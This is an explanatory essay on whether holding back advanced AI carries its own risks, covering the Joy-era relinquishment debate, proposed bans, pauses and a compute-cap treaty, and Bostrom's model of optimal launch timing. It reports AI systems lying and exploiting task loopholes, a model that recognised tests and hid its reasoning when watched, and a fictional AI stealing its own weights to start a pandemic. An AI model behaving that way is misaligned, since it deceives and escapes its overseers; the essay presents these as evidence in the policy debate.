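# Whether abstaining from developing advanced AI is itself a source of risk

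## What does it mean to say that not building AI is risky?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human abilities in most kinds of intellectual work. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction and ask governments and companies to stop, pause or slow down. These calls usually treat not building as the safe option, but critics reply that it has dangers of its own. In 2025 the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since everyone now alive is going to die anyway.

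### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a 2014 expert survey that used a lower standard, machines that could do most human jobs as well as a "typical" human. Superintelligence is well beyond both, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Bostrom doesn't define either term precisely because his argument doesn't depend on the exact boundary.

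Catastrophe probability is the chance that launching advanced AI ends in extinction or in irreversible loss of human control. It matters which outcome a figure covers. Bostrom's covers only extinction, and he points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might still leave people alive. Someone could therefore consistently put loss of control at 50% and extinction at 10%. It also matters whether a figure assumes that AI gets built. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* separates the chance that someone creates superintelligence this century from the chance of catastrophe afterwards. If those were 80% and 10%, the total danger would be 8%. Stopping lowers the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, while safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe if someone does. Most advocates of a pause want time for that research.

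Restraint is the umbrella word for any deliberate choice not to build advanced AI, or to build it later or more slowly. It comes in three forms:

- A ban has no end date. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global one that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.
- A pause has a time limit. Bostrom imagines American and Chinese projects running level and agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.
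- Pacing means carrying on at a deliberately reduced speed, for example by spacing out new models so that testing can keep up.

The lines between banning, delaying and slowing AI are blurry. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence after a very long delay. Governments also slow AI without meaning to, through chip export restrictions or taxes on data centres.

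### Where the argument came from

The dispute is older than today's AI companies. In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer firm Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because people might be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without uranium or a weapons laboratory. He thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He thought defensive shields would be as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against, so the alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, together with the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons.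 He admitted that verification would require inspecting commercial research on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. He also anticipated the objection that relinquishment would mean losing benefits, and warned against pursuing near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More called Joy's proposal to give up these technologies unworkable and unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. Giving up the technologies would be rational if it made extinction far less likely and sacrificed little, but he denied both. He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, so only responsible people would give the technologies up, and billions would go on dying of diseases that the technologies might cure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil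 was closer to Joy than his reputation suggests. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he agreed with Joy about most of the dangers but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that if governments close a whole field, the work moves underground, to people unrestrained by ethics or regulation. He was happy with "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment.

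Other critics doubted that a policy of relinquishment was needed, or that anyone could design one. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, thought Joy had ignored the role of society, which had already slowed nuclear power to a crawl through protests, regulation and treaties. They also thought robots posed little threat because computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, an argument that has aged badly. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, asked how anyone could choose in advance which technologies to forgo when people can't say even in hindsight whether cars were good for society. The same difficulty applies to promises that a technology will bring cures.

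For years, mostly futurists and philosophers discussed the question. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* narrowed it to AI and considered, among other things, whether faster computer chips are desirable. They probably aren't if one cares about the long-run future, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. By 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, were among those writing about superintelligence as a national security issue. Joy had asked all of humanity to hold back, but now a handful of companies can decide whether to do so themselves, and they have written their positions into their founding documents and safety rules.

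### Four claims in one phrase

More made several objections to Joy at once, and people who call abstaining risky today also tend to combine several claims. There are at least four, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

It can mean that people would miss out on benefits AI could have brought. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a patient who dies of Alzheimer's two years before AI would have produced a cure has lost a great deal. To test this claim, researchers would look at how much AI speeds up the discovery of treatments and what else delays them. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

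It can also mean that without advanced AI, we would be less able to deal with dangers unrelated to AI. Suppose someone releases an engineered virus, and nobody has the AI tools that could have designed a vaccine within days. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach is among those who argue that going without AI puts humanity's long-run survival at risk in this way. To assess the claim, we would need to estimate how likely such events are each year and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. On the second question, Bostrom thinks that near-AGI systems could themselves spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons.

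Another risk is that if a careful company stops, a careless rival may reach the same point a year later. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes a similar argument about states. It argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian governments could use for conquest. Whether this is a good reason not to stop depends on how far behind the rivals are, whether they would stop too, whether they are less careful, and how much of their progress comes from copying the leader. Bostrom says it is unclear who is currently ahead and that any lead is a few months.

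The remaining claim is that the halt itself does damage or never ends. Governments might agree to a two-year pause while chips keep improving, and developers could then jump straight to systems far beyond any they have experience with. This build-up is usually called an overhang. Or governments might keep renewing the pause. The relevant evidence includes past moratoria on other technologies, trends in computing power, and how states have enforced bans. Max More was already worried about enforcement in 2000, when his Extropy Institute essay described voluntary relinquishment as a utopian fantasy and coerced relinquishment as a dystopia.

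A critic can't just add these four together. If a rival launches AI soon after the careful developer stops, and the launch goes well, patients get their cures almost on time. If states enforce a halt so tightly that it might last forever, no rival is building AI. Bostrom sees this tension in international agreements, where tight enforcement makes a permanent halt more likely and loose enforcement leaves AI development to the least cooperative states. A critic can reasonably fear both futures but should give each its own probability, and because the futures exclude each other, those probabilities can't sum to more than one.

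### Compared with what?

Waiting is a loss only compared with what we expect to happen if we don't wait. A commuter who lets the 8:05 train go loses half an hour if it arrives on time, but she is better off having stayed on the platform if it breaks down in a tunnel.

About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A one-year pause in AI development would lead to that many additional deaths only if AI would eventually prevent nearly all such deaths, its launch would go well, and nothing else would have prevented them. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of them, the figure is about 6 million. If another developer would launch an equally good system on the original date, the pause would lead to no additional deaths. If the launch would have killed everyone, the pause would give the whole population an extra year.

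Progress without AI also changes the baseline risk of death. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years without AGI. Waiting fifty years for AGI would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does at today's mortality rates.

Even with restraint, the AI systems that companies have already built stay in use. A pause may prolong the period in which people face the dangers from those systems without better ones to help. So we have to compare two uncertain futures, one with restraint and one without, each with some chance of disaster.

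### Losing a benefit and suffering a harm

The word "risk" fits some of these outcomes better than others. In ordinary speech, a risk is a chance that something bad happens, which covers an engineered pandemic, a careless rival's accident and a repressive enforcement agency. A cure that never arrives is a harder case, because the patient is no worse off than if nobody had ever thought of AI. Many people hold that failing to help is less serious than doing harm, so they wouldn't judge a chemist who decides not to look for a new drug as they would a poisoner. People who judge actions purely by their results see little difference, and More came close to this view when he called holding back a form of complicity in death.

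Much depends on who is abstaining. A company that declines to build AI fails to provide something, whereas a government that bans it stops others from providing it, which is closer to taking something away. Kurzweil framed abstaining the second way when he asked whether to tell cancer patients that "we are canceling the development of all bioengineered treatments". But the distinction also counts against builders, because a company that launches AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone imposes that danger on people who never agreed to it. One can therefore accept that waiting has serious downsides and still think that launching needs the stronger justification.

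Whether abstaining from advanced AI is an existential risk also depends on how long it lasts. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A permanent ban might count as such a loss even though it harmed nobody in the usual sense, but a ten-year pause would not, unless it had permanent effects.

### Whose losses count, and how danger builds up

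On the person-affecting view, a policy is good or bad because of its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On the impersonal view, possible people whose existence depends on the choice count too. If a couple decides against having a third child, the happy life that child might have had is no loss to anyone on the person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view it is a reason, though perhaps a weak one, for having the child.

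The same split appears in the AI dispute. Extinction would kill everyone alive, and the impersonal view also counts the loss of every generation that might have followed. A delay of some decades is a small loss by comparison if it makes those generations more likely to exist, but many people alive today would die before it ended. In 2003 Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk. His 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and mostly favours much shorter delays. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once people have even a modest chance of much longer lives by other means, the person-affecting view again gives them reason to fear catastrophe.

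Dangers also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts, as when each year in a house with faulty wiring adds to the chance of a fire. A step risk comes once, with a transition, like crossing an icy road. Bostrom introduced the terms in *Superintelligence*, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk". The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest case of step risk. There is always some reason to leave a dangerous state sooner. With a step risk, there is no general presumption for haste or delay, because waiting can make the transition safer, for example if the ice is melting.

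Not building AI is risky because it prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers that AI could remove. Suppose that these dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that a successful launch of AI would remove them. Waiting ten years then adds about a 1% risk of extinction. The wait improves humanity's chance of survival if safety research in those years cuts the risk of the launch from 10% to 8%, but reduces it if the cut is only to 9.5%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) derives a general rule for this trade-off. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. Binder also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would make sense for humanity.

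The size of the background danger is disputed. In 2014 Bostrom judged it low next to the danger of AI. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections *Superintelligence 27* reports, was less sure. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may stop most civilisations before they spread through space. A runaway superintelligence that spread through space would be just as visible as its makers, which suggests that the obstacle is something other than AI, possibly something that comes before it. This is much weaker evidence of background danger if the obstacle lies in our past, for instance at the origin of life.

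## What is the case for holding back?

Most people who want to stop or slow AI reason roughly like this:

1. An AI much smarter than humans may pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. Nobody has a method that can rule this out.
3. If such a system took control, people could not take it back.
4. People can end a delay if it turns out to be unnecessary.
5. So it is better to wait too long than to launch too soon.

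This version of the argument requires only that disaster is possible and that nobody can rule it out. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Soares was slightly more cautious in an interview with Persuasion, calling everyone's death the most likely outcome. A critic who shows that the two are overconfident still has to answer the more modest argument.

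### Goals that nobody intended

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way engineers make AI systems, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Nobody can tell from the numbers what a system will do in a new situation.

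They also argue that training a system to succeed gives it goals, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. It protects its queen and sets traps, whether or not it feels anything. But the goals may not be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and we ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. If training goes wrong in a similar way, a superintelligence could have a strange goal and no use for people.

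Kraus thinks evolution is a poor guide here because AI developers can stop partway, test the results and change course, which no engineer could do with evolution. Developers also have customers and laws to satisfy. Proponents answer that developers already do this and still don't get what they want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. A model that cheats on a coding test isn't planning a takeover, so this is weak evidence for the book's conclusion, but it is decent evidence that AI may pursue goals nobody intended.

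### Can anyone rule it out?

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio complains that people who tell him not to worry can't show him a method for reliably controlling even current general-purpose systems. He thinks the burden of proof is on them because the stakes are so high.

Testing has since become harder in some ways. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, safety testers found that OpenAI's 2026 model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell that it's being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

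Perhaps the best reason for optimism, according to Kraus, is that AI could speed up alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Developers would use each generation of models to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that humans couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Scher and colleagues add that early AGIs would have to be either already aligned or useful despite being misaligned, and they doubt that developers could be confident of either.

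Kraus finds this too pessimistic, since a system might be both clever enough to contribute useful ideas and safe enough to work with. That seems right, but a plan that might work could still end in disaster. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a position in between. According to Reed (2026), he thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI goes beyond human level.

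### No second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures, but a space probe's defects often show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to such a probe. Developers can safely test only AIs that are too weak to kill everyone, and safety methods that work on those AIs may fail on a stronger one, just as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars.

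One objection is that intelligence isn't the same as power. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology labs and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that people could block each of these steps, for example by improving security at AI companies and labs, or by using cheaper AI models to constantly monitor the powerful one. By then there might also be billions of other capable AIs with reasons to resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those AIs might cooperate with each other and exclude us, because nobody would know how to steer them either.

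Kraus also asks why there should be a sharp break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that could end the world. If abilities grow gradually, developers might learn from a series of survivable failures. If these objections are right, a total failure is less likely but still irreversible, so the case for holding back depends on how likely such a failure is.

Scher and colleagues use a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept, but the figures they cite are for different outcomes. Bengio gives a 20% chance that things turn out "catastrophic". In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, so most gave less. But Scher and colleagues also note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison would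 still be a reason for caution if the true chance of extinction were 1%.

### Can people undo a delay?

A government that has waited too long to allow an AI launch can still allow it next year, but it can't undo a disastrous one. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value", and it depends on the government learning something while it waits.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a ten-year delay subtracts 3 from either value. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, launching now is worth 90 on average. Waiting is worth 97 if ten years of research would certainly find and fix the problem, but only 87 if the research would achieve nothing. Waiting is therefore better only if the research has more than a 30% chance of success. Proponents of waiting have to say what people would do with the time, as well as argue that a launch, unlike a delay,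 is irreversible.

Delay isn't fully reversible either. Ending a halt wouldn't bring back people who died waiting for a cure, and a halt might be hard to lift. Bengio accepts that delay has drawbacks, but he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than take "the risk of all dying or losing our freedom and democracy".

### What the time would be for

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to give up superintelligence forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it can't, because researchers would eventually find cheaper methods or someone would get around the ban. They also think it shouldn't last forever. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars, and they reject the idea that we must either race ahead or let civilisation fade out on one planet. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence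 Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence people could steer might bring great abundance.

*Why would making humans smarter help?* favors using the time gained by holding back to make some humans smarter. It compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who regularly thought they had found the secret of making gold and were always wrong. In its view, alignment is solvable, but people aren't yet good at knowing when they have solved it, though researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might be. The plan's proponents admit that it is very uncertain and recommend exploring others.

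The essay *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) disputes the plan, arguing that repeated embryo selection might in theory produce people with IQs of 300 or more. They would in effect be a successor species, and the rest of us would have no obvious reason to trust them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want only modest enhancement, which would leave people with essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. The plan would also be slow, because children born from selected embryos would need at least twenty years to become researchers. This helps explain why its supporters talk about halting AI for decades.

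### The draft treaty

Members of Congress were among those who asked Yudkowsky and Soares for concrete proposals, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on their book's website. MIRI's governance researchers wrote a draft treaty in response, and Scher and colleagues published a full version in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would not build superintelligence or let anyone else build it on their territory.

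Nobody can tell in advance how capable a new model will be, so the limits apply to the amount of computation used to train it, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so this limit is lower than what some existing models needed.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and they may use only methods on an approved list.
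- Below 10²² FLOP, developers don't need permission.
- Further training of existing models is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The treaty would also ban some research. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it unavoidable here.

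To verify all this, governments would first have to find the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would trace existing chips through supply chains, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to pass 10²², so smaller secret runs would still be feasible.

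Governments would monitor research by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Countries that openly broke the rules would face sanctions, and if those failed, coalition members could take other steps to disrupt their projects.

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose has no fixed end date. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot compared with the current race, but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want the agreement to be able to last for decades, with leaders able to end it earlier. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can control misuse. But the draft gives the United States and China each a veto over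 changes to the limits, so either could prolong the halt after the other was ready to end it.

They acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

### More moderate proposals

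In December 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI". She was puzzled that people who feared AI might destroy the world put so little thought into slowing it down. She pointed out that companies can turn down projects and regulators can require more tests, whereas these people seemed to assume that slowing down would take something like a world government. She also questioned the idea that countries are stuck in an arms race. Racing makes sense if the winner gains a huge advantage, but if the winner's AI would probably kill everyone, leaders who understood this would have a selfish reason to stop.

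In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause. No major lab paused. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little.

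The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, with no time limit, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can happen safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". People can sign it without believing that disaster is likely. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that people found the statement pleasant to sign because it was vague, and that they wouldn't like any actual policy that implemented it. The MIRI draft suggests what such a policy might involve, including inspectors in data centres and limits on research. But those who reject it still have to say how else they would prevent an unsafe launch.

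*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes to "close the gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence and to build other kinds of AI instead. 80,000 Hours describes two milder options. With safety checkpoints, companies continue until a model shows a dangerous ability, and then have to prove that they can control it before they go further. This depends on safety tests, which Astra could often recognise. With a speed limit, governments cap the computing power that goes into any one model and raise the cap slowly. But better methods let companies do more with the same computing power.

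None of these proposals would take away the AI that people already use. The 2023 letter encouraged labs to make existing systems safer and more accurate. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide during a moratorium. The MIRI draft lets people keep using current models and makes exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. 80,000 Hours argues that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine. If so, people would lose less by waiting than critics suggest, because they would miss only what better models could have added. However, Yudkowsky and Soares say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI "can't exist", in which case someone else would have to run the models.

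### Is AGI inevitable?

Restraint would achieve little if someone were going to build AGI soon regardless of what others did. Scher and colleagues mention that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, has said he joined the race because it would happen without him. If every developer thinks this way, they can all end up in a race that none of them wanted.

The practical argument that AGI isn't inevitable is that building it currently seems to require rare chips and skills, which a few governments could control. Governments have also restrained other technologies, such as biological weapons, though those offered much less profit. The argument weakens as costs fall. Even Yudkowsky and Soares expect someone to build superintelligence eventually, and deny only that it has to happen soon. They also oppose waiting for clearer warning signs, because nobody knows at what point AI becomes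 dangerous, and a ban gets harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve.

### Consent

A company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who had no say in the decision. Bengio compares this to pollution, where a company makes the profit and everyone bears the harm. Governments can often make polluters pay for the damage, but after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. The 2023 letter similarly says that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make such decisions.

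Imposing risk on people without their consent can't always be wrong. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. We accept this because the danger is small, most people benefit from cars, and elected governments set the rules. But a 10% chance of extinction isn't small, and even if an elected government approved the launch of a superintelligence, it could speak only for its own citizens. A farmer in Kenya would face the same danger from an American superintelligence as someone in California, but would have no vote on it.

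Critics of restraint can appeal to consent too. A cancer patient who would accept a 10% risk for the chance of a cure hasn't agreed to a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for public support before anyone goes ahead, and one could ask for the same before a ban. Opinion polls don't yet settle whether the public supports going ahead or a ban. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours, but that doesn't show how much risk they would accept for a cancer cure or how long they would wait for one.

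## Would people alive today gain if superintelligence came sooner?

The central example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is also a patient who would risk death for a cure. There Bostrom leaves future generations aside and asks which launch date would be best for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than other writers' comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months. He will probably be fine on any given day, but the risk adds up. The operation may kill him, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. He could also postpone it in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but he might die before he finds one.

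Heart patients usually decide for themselves whether to have surgery, and their surgeons know roughly how often the operation works. Neither is true of superintelligence, but the comparison still helps because it suggests what one would have to estimate.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median person is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

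Let x be the catastrophe probability, which here means the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So the break-even point is about 97%. He calls this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and suicides. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even point would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

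When critics objected to the 97% figure, Bostrom replied that he had never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. Launching with a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately still gives people 140 years on average, but that average isn't enough to decide whether anyone should take the gamble. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. If five years of research would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, waiting would raise the average from 140 years to well over 1,000.

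### How long to wait

The next model allows for waiting. It needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- g is the fraction by which safety research cuts that chance each year. If g is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

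To treat time as continuous, Bostrom converts g into a rate r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). If the launch happens at time t, people can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they get if it does. To find the best date, we set the derivative of E(t) to zero, which gives

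p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The left side is the risk that remains at time t. People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to the level on the right. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best time is now.

Suppose launching superintelligence today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, people should launch once the risk is below 69%, so they should launch now. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is 19%, which takes about 9.4 years to reach. At 90% a year, the threshold is 1%, which takes about 1.7 years.

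An early launch is best when progress in reducing the risk of failure is either slow or fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%. That relative gain of 1% is smaller than each person's 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the first year raises the chance of success to 55%, which is well worth the wait, but later years add less and eventually don't make up for the deaths. If it falls by 90% a year, nearly all the risk is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. From the same starting risk, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

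In the 10% case, waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. About a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch, and the rest would still face a 19% chance of being killed. If research instead halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 3.9 years and life expectancy would be about 1,230 years. Speeding up safety research can therefore help people more than choosing the best launch date does.

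### Deaths per day

The argument for haste relies heavily on the 170,000 deaths that occur each day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. But in the model, 2.5% of people die in the first year, which would be about 205 million. The model's figure is higher because it uses a constant death rate. A constant 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average, but most people alive today are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades.

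This matters when progress is slow, as in the case where the 50% risk falls by 1% a year. Launching a year later would save half a percent of humanity on average, or 41 million people. Some 62 million people would die during that year, but launching now would have killed half of them anyway, so 31 million would miss out on the long life. With real death rates, waiting a year is therefore better than launching now. The advantage shrinks as the people now alive get older, so this supports only a fairly short wait.

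The argument from daily deaths doesn't have to assume 1,400-year lives. If we count only deaths, a year's delay loses at most 62 million lives, and cutting the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points saves as many in expectation. The argument is therefore strong if another year of research would cut the risk by less than that, but it weakens as the cut gets larger.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

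Bostrom then varies the assumptions. These are the best waiting times when the initial risk is 50%:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Basic model | Future discounted at 3% a year | Discounted, and life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

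Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, a year of life three decades from now counts for about 40% of one today. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never, the break-even risk is 97% when people value distant years as much as near ones, but 44% with this discounting.

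If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises again, to 72%. Bostrom considers even larger improvements because he expects superintelligence to bring great abundance as well as health, but past a certain point they make little difference. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait at any risk above 34%, however good life afterwards would be, because waiting improves their chances of living to see it. For the same reason, the 1,400-year figure, which critics find arbitrary, has little effect on the result. In the basic model with risk falling 10% a year, replacing it with a million years would raise the launch threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

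Discounting the future more heavily can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. When only the length of life counts, impatient people should wait longer, because most of the benefit comes in the far future. But they want the launch sooner if it would make life much better. In the case with 10% progress and lives twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

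Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, because the second forty years are worth less to them than the first. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula from economics, in which a life of x years has a value proportional to x^(1−γ). A higher γ means more caution. Studies in health economics suggest a γ of about 0.26, which makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much. The break-even risk in the simple choice falls from 97% to 93%. With discounting and lives twice as good, it falls from 72% to 61%. Caution therefore lengthens the waits somewhat but doesn't reverse the result.

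### A pause at the end

In the analysis so far, anyone can launch AGI at any time and safety research moves at a steady pace. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, when they can test it under controlled conditions and use its help. He expects safety research to then move very fast for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and at the old pace for several years, followed by very slow work on fundamental problems.

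Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives and research at first reduces it at a rate of 70% a year. A four-month pause would then lower the risk to about 13%. Even at the model's high death rate, people have only a 0.8% chance of dying in those four months, so the pause is clearly worthwhile. Pausing stops being worthwhile once further research reduces the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths during the delay. In most of the model's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

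If people could also speed up the work before AGI, they often should, because a month of research on the actual system reduces the risk more than a month of research before it exists. In one example, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

This result depends heavily on the burst of progress. If an AI can tell when it is being tested, as OpenAI's Astra often could, researchers will learn less from studying it. The result also depends on the developer being able to pause. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, but many of the pauses he recommends are longer than that. A developer who hurries to AGI and then can't pause takes on the risk of hurrying without the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

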